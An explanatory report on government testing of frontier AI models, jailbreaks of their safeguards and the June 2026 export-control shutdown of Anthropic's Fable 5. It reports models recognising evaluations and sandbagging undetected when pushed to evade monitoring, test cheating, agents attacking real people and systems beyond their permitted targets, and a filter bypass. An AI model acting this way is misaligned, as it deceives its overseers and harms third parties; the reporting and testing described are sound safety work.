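Testers may have only a few days to assess a model. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online on July 16 and planned to publish its parameters by July 27, and UK AISI and CAISI released their assessment on July 23. UK AISI and CAISI could also run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was larger than for other models, whose estimates came from a wider set of tasks.

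Testing safeguards also takes time. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that UK AISI bypassed some of the filters on the launch version of Fable 5 within a few hours, but took about two days to extend the method to longer attacks. A one-day test would have missed the more serious result.

Checking the results adds to the delay. UK AISI has warned that fast release schedules could leave outside testers too little time to look for cheating. Cheating had already seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can heavily influence when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

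**The model can change after the test.** Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts when UK AISI first tested it. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model later finished it in 6 of 10. That increase could be partly luck, but the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. UK AISI also tested early checkpoints of Opus 5, so the scores may not match those of the version customers received. Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change, which can happen within days.

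**Scores rise with the computing budget.** No model that UK AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to its *More compute, more capability* (2026). A test that stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded no successes.

The same study estimated models' "time horizons", meaning the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, in this case 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon on short cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a small budget can also understate how fast models are improving.

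UK AISI and Irregular found in their joint study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The institute gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. With a limit of 50 million tokens, a single attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but testing becomes expensive because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. An attacker can concentrate on one target and may be able to spend far more on it than the testers did.

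Better tools and small changes in method can also raise a score. In one version of ExploitBench, the scaffold tells the model to keep trying if it gives up early, which raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14 points out of 16. UK AISI led the cybersecurity part of a 2025 international exercise that focused on testing methods because earlier exercises had shown how much they affected the results. Attackers can keep improving their tools after release, so a score from one simple scaffold is better read as a minimum for what the model can do.

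**Some tests have become too easy.** Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in UK AISI's set of short cyber challenges on every attempt, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. When a model gets everything right, testers cannot tell how much harder a task it could handle. Anthropic has stopped reporting results on CyberGym, a public benchmark, for this reason. Mythos 5.1 scores 98% on Anthropic's Firefox task, so that test is close to having the same problem.

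Scores on ExploitBench also rose sharply within months. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, the strongest models could run code of their choice on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. By September, OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. UK AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and a live response to attacks. These will be harder for models to finish, and should also give a better indication of how models would perform against organisations that have security staff.

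**A model may detect that it is being tested.** In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, an open-source agent in one of the institute's test environments worked out the institute's name despite initial precautions and pieced together part of its research history. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length, according to the news site Forkast.

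A model that recognises a test may behave as usual, but it could also act more cautiously or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. Researchers call the latter sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform in evaluations without being caught when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This shows that the model can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored the use of Opus 5 inside the company.

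Testers can compare several versions of a model, read its reasoning and examine its internal activity, but these methods may miss a hidden ability or fail to predict how the model will act outside the test. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its pre-release checks had not indicated misbehaviour this severe.

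## What have government tests found, and what changed as a result?

AI companies test their own models with more time and better access than most outsiders get. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company had the new model write new replies in real conversations with an older one. OpenAI also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before launch. A government test adds something if it catches a problem the company missed or helps officials learn what a model can do. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives both as reasons for the work. Outsiders can check only whether a test caught a missed problem, and only when somebody publishes the result.

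### How many results are public

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, according to NIST. Counting later work, it has published at least seven reports on particular models or groups of models:

- Two joint reports with UK AISI cover American models that the institutes tested before release. They are an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024, and OpenAI's o1, in December 2024.
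- Five cover Chinese models: one on several DeepSeek models, and one each on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

NIST gave its count before the Kimi K3 report came out in July, so the known reports account for at most six of the 40-odd evaluations, or under 15%. Only about 5% of the evaluations led to a known public report on an American model before its release. These shares are rough because NIST has not said whether it counts a report on several models once or several times.

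The later reports include American models only for comparison. NIST's report on GLM-5.2, for instance, examines that model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and compares it with earlier American and Chinese models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, values this work because it helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. After officials told CAISI to pause its public reports in June, he wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Similar reports on American models could also help businesses choose between them.

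CAISI and NIST have still published some work during the pause. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But CAISI had released the Kimi K3 assessment on July 23, about six weeks after news of the pause. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on draft testing guidance. The pause also cannot explain why CAISI is not known to have published any report on an unreleased American model in the 18 months before it.

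Britain has published more, though for a long time it did not name most of the models it tested. Raconteur, a British business magazine, reported that UK AISI had issued only two detailed evaluations while testing 22 other models anonymously. The institute had recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts to break models' safeguards. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. Anonymous totals show an industry-wide problem, but a hospital cannot use them to decide which model to buy. In 2026 UK AISI published several findings about named models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

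### Repairs that followed a test

The fullest accounts of repairs are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published that September. They describe three pieces of work.

| What the testers examined | What they found | Time to fix | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user (CAISI) | Two security flaws | One business day | None described |
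| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse (UK AISI) | Problems that filled more than a dozen detailed reports | Not given | Yes, in repeated rounds |
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect jailbreaks (both institutes) | Several ways past the filters | Not given | Testers received later versions; no results given |

The two flaws in **ChatGPT Agent** could, under certain conditions, have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on any website where that person had logged in. CAISI's staff at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because the product's other protections blocked them. But the team included specialists in both ordinary software security and AI agents, and by combining the two fields it found an attack that worked about half the time. CAISI had seen the product before launch but did this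 testing on the released version, so the quick repair protected people who were already using it.

UK AISI tested **OpenAI's biological safeguards** over a longer period, from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again, with the two meeting about once a week. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's code, retrained the filters, or better enforced its rules against misuse. UK AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak, one method that works for many harmful requests, took advanced techniques. It also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the user.

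OpenAI gave UK AISI help that a criminal would lack, letting it read the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse and switching off account bans during the tests. Some of the reported weaknesses would have been much harder to find without this help, so not all of the dozen reports describe an easy route for attackers. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other testing on these safeguards, and its account does not separate the improvement due to UK AISI from the rest.

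CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's filters before the launch of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and kept testing afterwards. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found. After they found one universal jailbreak, the company restructured its safeguards, because a patch against that single method would not have stopped similar ones.

Almost all public evidence about the repairs comes from the companies that built these products. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the government's work led to "concrete security improvements", but refers readers to the company posts for details. UK AISI's short account does the same. Neither company had much reason to describe a finding that it chose not to act on.

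### Changes in 2026

Published findings from 2026 include more about what models can do and fewer about repairs. For example, UK AISI's results for Claude Opus 5 were mainly scores on simulated networks. A high score gives a company a reason to add safeguards or choose customers carefully, but it does not identify a defect to fix.

The year's clearest fix was Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, but Amazon had reported the problem and CAISI only checked the classifier. An outside check is still useful in such cases, because a company that repairs its own filter may test it only against the attack it already knows about.

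In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems rely on. It is not clear what OpenAI changed in response. A filter can block a type of request, but a company may have to retrain a model that takes harmful steps during a permitted task.

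One test led UK AISI to change its own security. On July 28, three days after the evaluation began, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and the institute discovered that agents had targeted real people and organisations. Two of the 19 events involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. The institute told OpenAI on August 3. According to OpenAI, the instructions had listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. On October 1 UK AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

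### Has a test held up a release?

The public accounts of these tests describe no case in which a government test delayed, narrowed or stopped a release. Some of the 2025 fixes were made before a launch and may have delayed it, but neither company mentions a delay.

The cases closest to a change prompted by government testing began with a government request or order. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners because officials asked it to, and nobody has published a test result that explains the request. The same month, an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, as DiMolfetta reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026).

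Secrecy may be one reason the record is so thin. According to Gizmodo, CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally while its reports were paused. Some of its tests also take place in classified settings. Companies may therefore have fixed serious problems or postponed launches without telling anyone outside the government. But customers would have noticed if a company missed an announced release date, even if they never learned why.

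Or the models may have been safe enough to release. This is plausible for the hacking abilities of the 2024 models, which could not complete UK AISI's expert-level puzzles, but much less so for the strongest models of 2026. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report says testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. But a vulnerability does not always justify holding back a product. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in one business day, and the best safeguards have become harder to beat. For some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier.

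If CAISI or UK AISI found a serious danger, it could warn the company and other officials, but it could not stop the company from releasing the model. Both institutes depend on companies for access to unreleased models, which may make them reluctant to publish a damaging result.

Governments' lack of power to block a release best explains why no block has been documented, because it applies to every test in both countries. Secrecy better explains why outsiders can't count the repairs. The two can also reinforce each other, since a company has less to lose by ignoring a warning if its customers will never hear about it.

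### What governments add

Governments know things about threats that companies do not. Anthropic credits CAISI and UK AISI with expertise in intelligence analysis and in working out how an attacker would behave. It also worked on nuclear safeguards with national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons. Anthropic described this work as combining the government's knowledge of the subject with the company's technical skill. A company cannot safely judge an answer about weapon design if it does not know which details are dangerous, and the government cannot simply hand over a list of them. The NSA has a similar advantage in cybersecurity, because it may know which weaknesses foreign spies are already using.

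Governments can also compare rival companies' models under the same conditions, including with filters switched off. OpenAI is unlikely to give Anthropic an unfiltered copy of its strongest model, but both companies have given government testers such access. Using comparisons of this kind, CAISI estimated that the best American models tended to lead the best Chinese ones by about eight months. It first checked that it had set up DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly by reproducing one of the developer's reported scores.

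In July 2026, UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders can use this gap to guess how long they have before a capability now limited to a few vetted customers appears in a model anyone can download.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

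The 2025 fixes also suggest that testers do better with months of access than with a single short review. Both companies wrote that ongoing work with the institutes had uncovered more than one-off evaluations could. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards lasted about three months, while the June 2026 order allows at most 30 days.

### What private evaluators already supply

Organisations outside government can do much of this work. Irregular runs simulated network attacks, Apollo Research looks for deception, and METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic also pays members of the public to report flaws. It says these programmes bring in many varied reports, but that specialist teams are better at finding complex problems.

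Private groups can compare companies too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the tests, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break.

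FAR.AI named the weakest products, which CAISI has not done for American models in any recent public report. But FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 covers only the attacks it tried. UK AISI had got past some of the filters on that model's launch version within hours, so a good score from one tester does not prove that a safeguard works.

Private evaluators usually need a company's permission to test an unreleased model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on evaluators they select. That is an overstatement, given what CAISI and UK AISI have found, but those institutes also need companies' consent, so they are not fully independent either.

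Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that models are improving faster than anyone's ability to verify them, and calls for public, standardised safety benchmarks. A university or a small company could then repeat a test without waiting for officials to release the result. Public benchmarks have a drawback in cybersecurity, because developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen. Governments would still need some secret tests, especially those based on intelligence about real attackers.

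## What happens when a government objects to a release?

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models that the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), identifies the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

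Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shared the same parameters, as did their 5.1 successors. The public got Fable 5, with strict cyber filters, and vetted partners in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5. Anyone who completely bypassed Fable 5's filters would have the hacking ability of Mythos 5.

### From launch to shutdown

Amazon's researchers found a way around some of the filters while testing Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the news reached the government almost by accident. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest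 investors, having invested at least $13 billion.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Fortune (2026) also reported the 90-minute deadline, citing a source familiar with Anthropic. If the deadline ran from the 1 p.m. call, it expired almost three hours before the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m.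 Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Some officials had distrusted Anthropic for weeks. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

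This history may explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Concern about who the vetted partners were would be a reason to take the model away from them, whereas Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's filters was not, because the partners already had Mythos 5 with fewer filters. But an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its talks with the company.

### What testers knew before the launch

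Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on June 9, and officials did not object, according to Axios' source close to the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

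UK AISI had tested both models. It had got past some of Fable 5's filters and was still working on longer attacks when Anthropic released the model.

It is less clear whether CAISI tested Fable 5 before its release or only after the order. The cyber section of the system card that Anthropic published at launch names UK AISI but not CAISI. On June 30 Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the original safeguards and their replacements, but it gave no dates.

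The system card described a bypass that was arguably more serious than Amazon's. Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox despite Anthropic's filters, which were very similar to Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version of the filters. Anthropic's safeguards did better in other tests. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to beat similar filters and found only two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single task. An automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

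So on launch day, anyone who read the card could see that the filters were strong and that skilled people could sometimes beat them.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models on the same problems and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

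Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

Officials considered the jailbreak much more serious. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein. Sacks also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

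At first, the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the order contained no specific details of the threat. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. He defended the decision at a House hearing in July, saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When members of Congress pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. No CAISI finding from before the order is public.

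Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the same method might have produced with more work. A filter that lets through one request to find flaws may let through a more dangerous one, and the model behind this filter was far better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits. UK AISI had already extended its own jailbreak from single questions to some multi-step attacks. Officials therefore had a reasonable case for pausing Fable 5 for a few days while testers found out what else Amazon's method could produce, but a much weaker case for requiring every foreign user of both models to have a licence.

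More broadly, Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks only a specific behaviour, should not be grounds for recalling a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people. It wrote that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Whether this is right depends on the government's standard, which it did not publish. If any known jailbreak is enough for a recall, Anthropic is right, because UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has examined. According to press accounts in June, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no company knows how to build. But one official told Axios that only models at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its own national security systems were ready. That narrower rule would have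 affected very few models in June, though more would reach the threshold as competitors caught up.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted that this led some people to suspect deliberate targeting. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. The administration's request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that it was also worried about the technology, although it had given Anthropic an order rather than a request.

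### How an export-control letter works

Executive Order 14409, signed ten days earlier, had ruled out compulsory licensing under its testing provisions. The Commerce Department instead used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence before certain goods, software or technical information go to foreigners.

The department usually does this through public rules. In urgent cases, it can send an "is informed" letter to privately notify one company that it immediately needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but the letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic covered every foreign national.

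It also covered foreigners living in the United States, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that it might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else, so it shut the models down worldwide.

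A company that receives such a letter has few protections:

- **Notice.** The department does not have to warn the company or consult the public first. Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, do not have to sign off on a letter. Commerce can therefore impose a restriction alone, while a company that applies for a licence to get around it faces several departments.
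- **Evidence.** Anthropic had to comply with a letter that did not explain the specific danger. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties for disobeying.
- **Appeal.** Commerce's regulations generally let an affected company appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, in this case Kessler. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. That leaves harder arguments, such as that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

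Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked when officials had first raised concerns, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the restriction. They also asked whether the department had skipped the consultation that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. One problem, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is that a regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, while the order applied to people from any country. Another is that someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, not its parameters or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The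 House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under those rules, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

The department could argue that access to a model can transfer some of its abilities. A foreign company can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible because certain answers might count as controlled technical information. But this argument supports a ban on dangerous answers better than a ban on all foreign use. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

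Anthropic, which had recently filed to sell shares to the public, obeyed the order within five hours. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The government can control a release even with a power that courts might reject, if the company can't risk waiting for a ruling.

### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14, but the talks had stalled by June 16. Officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). They did not publicly set criteria for deciding when it had done so.

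On June 26 Lutnick removed the licence requirement for approved organisations using Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

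In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised to:

- give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before release;
- assign staff to work with government evaluators;
- tell officials about serious jailbreaks and share the fixes for independent testing;
- provide computing power for government tests and research.

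Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on added ability, since older models could do the same work. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about a score instead of the words "narrow" and "cyber weapon".

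Even with the new safeguards, Anthropic expected people to find more jailbreaks. It also wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which the Commerce Department had considered weak enough to justify an emergency order.

Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Officials also kept some influence after the legal controls ended. On June 30, only some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for its other American and foreign partners.

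### What defenders lost

Losing Fable 5 probably made little difference to security work, because its filters already sent most cyber requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout. Losing Mythos 5 mattered more. Approved US partners could not use it for two weeks, and partners abroad had to wait longer. Axios reported that the withdrawal had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

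Partners may have been able to fall back on Mythos Preview, because the order did not cover it and Anthropic left its other models running. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit in 71% of attempts on Anthropic's Firefox test, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. No public count exists of the repairs that the shutdown delayed, but two weeks with a slightly weaker model would be a much smaller setback than losing AI help altogether.

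The new classifier has a longer-lasting drawback. Anthropic said the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. Moussouris's objection applies here too. If finding flaws in a program counts as a jailbreak, each fix to block jailbreaks takes away some of the help defenders need.

Attackers had other tools. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. He thought the government should concentrate on making computer systems harder to attack. An export order also does not restrict models from Chinese companies, such as Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic said could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report.

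### Is testing still voluntary?

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to start the release with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

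OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave access to about 20 companies. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. But it had not expected the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) uses softer language, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Telling officials who the partners are does not give them the power to refuse, as requiring their approval would. OpenAI also wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users.

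CAISI then tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The administration had cleared the model by July 8, and OpenAI released it to the public on July 9.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
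| What they used | A compulsory licence for foreign access | A request |
| Stated penalty for refusing | Civil and criminal penalties | None |
| Who had access during the restrictions | Nobody at first; approved US organisations could use Mythos 5 from June 26 | About 20 approved companies |
| How long the public waited | 19 days for Fable 5 to return | 13 days after the limited launch |

OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, and legally it was. Fear of an export order cannot explain all of its cooperation, since it had started showing GPT-5.6 to officials before June 12. But by the time the government asked it to limit the launch, OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose its two best models within hours of what officials called a refusal, so it had good reason to expect serious consequences if it refused.

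Kessler made the threat explicit in July, when a member of Congress questioned whether the government could make the next company come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The threat applied to companies that did not follow the route in the June executive order.

Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI, told officials when it would release Fable 5, and let government testers attack the safeguards. The government still issued an order three days after launch. Voluntary testing comes with no promise that the government won't intervene after a model's release.

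Companies can still decline to hand over a model for testing. In late June, Meta had no agreement with CAISI and was under pressure to sign one, but had not been ordered to. "Voluntary" no longer describes the process well once officials object to a model with advanced hacking ability. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI each wanted to release such a model or keep one on the market, and neither could until the administration agreed.

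## Why do some people say industry should lead?

Two weeks before the government's order against Anthropic, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published an argument for letting companies lead. In *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington* (2026), Shane Tews wrote that threats now change within hours and that government "simply cannot move fast enough".

Tews argues that for decades software was full of flaws, but attackers did not know where they were, and people discovered new ones slowly enough for software makers to fix them. Models such as Mythos mean that software makers can no longer rely on having that time, and the companies that build these models have the technical knowledge to see the danger and respond to it. Tews concludes that companies should act first and that official standards should follow what works in practice. Tews also thinks that a government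 agency running a programme like Project Glasswing would have moved too slowly.

Tews wants government to be a "fast-follow partner". Companies would send federal evaluators information about new flaws continuously instead of in periodic reports. Officials would turn successful practices into standards, set minimum requirements to prevent the worst outcomes, and make sure the leading AI companies were not the only ones allowed to compete. Tews also supports CAISI's testing of models before release. But the article does not describe what the minimum requirements would be or who would enforce them, so a company could agree with the whole proposal without knowing what it would have to do.

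In June 2026, the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, objected to the federal clearinghouse proposed in Executive Order 14409, which would coordinate the search for software flaws, the checking of reports and the distribution of patches. It also called the order's provisions on testing and trusted partners an "unnecessary, centralized gatekeeping regime". The group expected federal review to delay tools that defenders need and to give companies a chance to capture their regulator. It added that an earlier federal scheme for sharing threat information had lost most of its participants.

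The group prefers decentralised disclosure, in which an AI company gives its model directly to software makers and network operators. They search their own systems and report what they find under accepted norms. An operator has a financial reason to protect its network. It also knows which other systems depend on a program, so it is less likely to write a patch that breaks them. Many operators can work at the same time without sending every report through one office.

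In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro (2026) gave the government a larger role. They wrote for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos. In their view, federal agencies had worked mainly on securing AI systems and had done little to protect everything else from attackers who use AI. They proposed shared environments where agencies and AI companies would test models against realistic attacks, early warnings about new attack techniques, and security frameworks that NIST and CISA would keep up to date. They also wanted Congress to provide a one-time $500 million in matching credits for using frontier models to find and reduce flaws in critical or widely used systems.

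ITIF's proposal addresses a weakness in the argument from incentives. A water company may have a strong incentive to protect its network but lack the money or staff to do it. Kertai and Castro mention that state and local governments often have this problem.

All three articles use Project Glasswing as an example of what industry can do. Whether it supports their argument depends on which of four stages became faster: finding a flaw, telling the people who can repair it, fixing the code, or installing the fix. Finding flaws much faster may protect nobody if the other stages take as long as before.

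### Who got access

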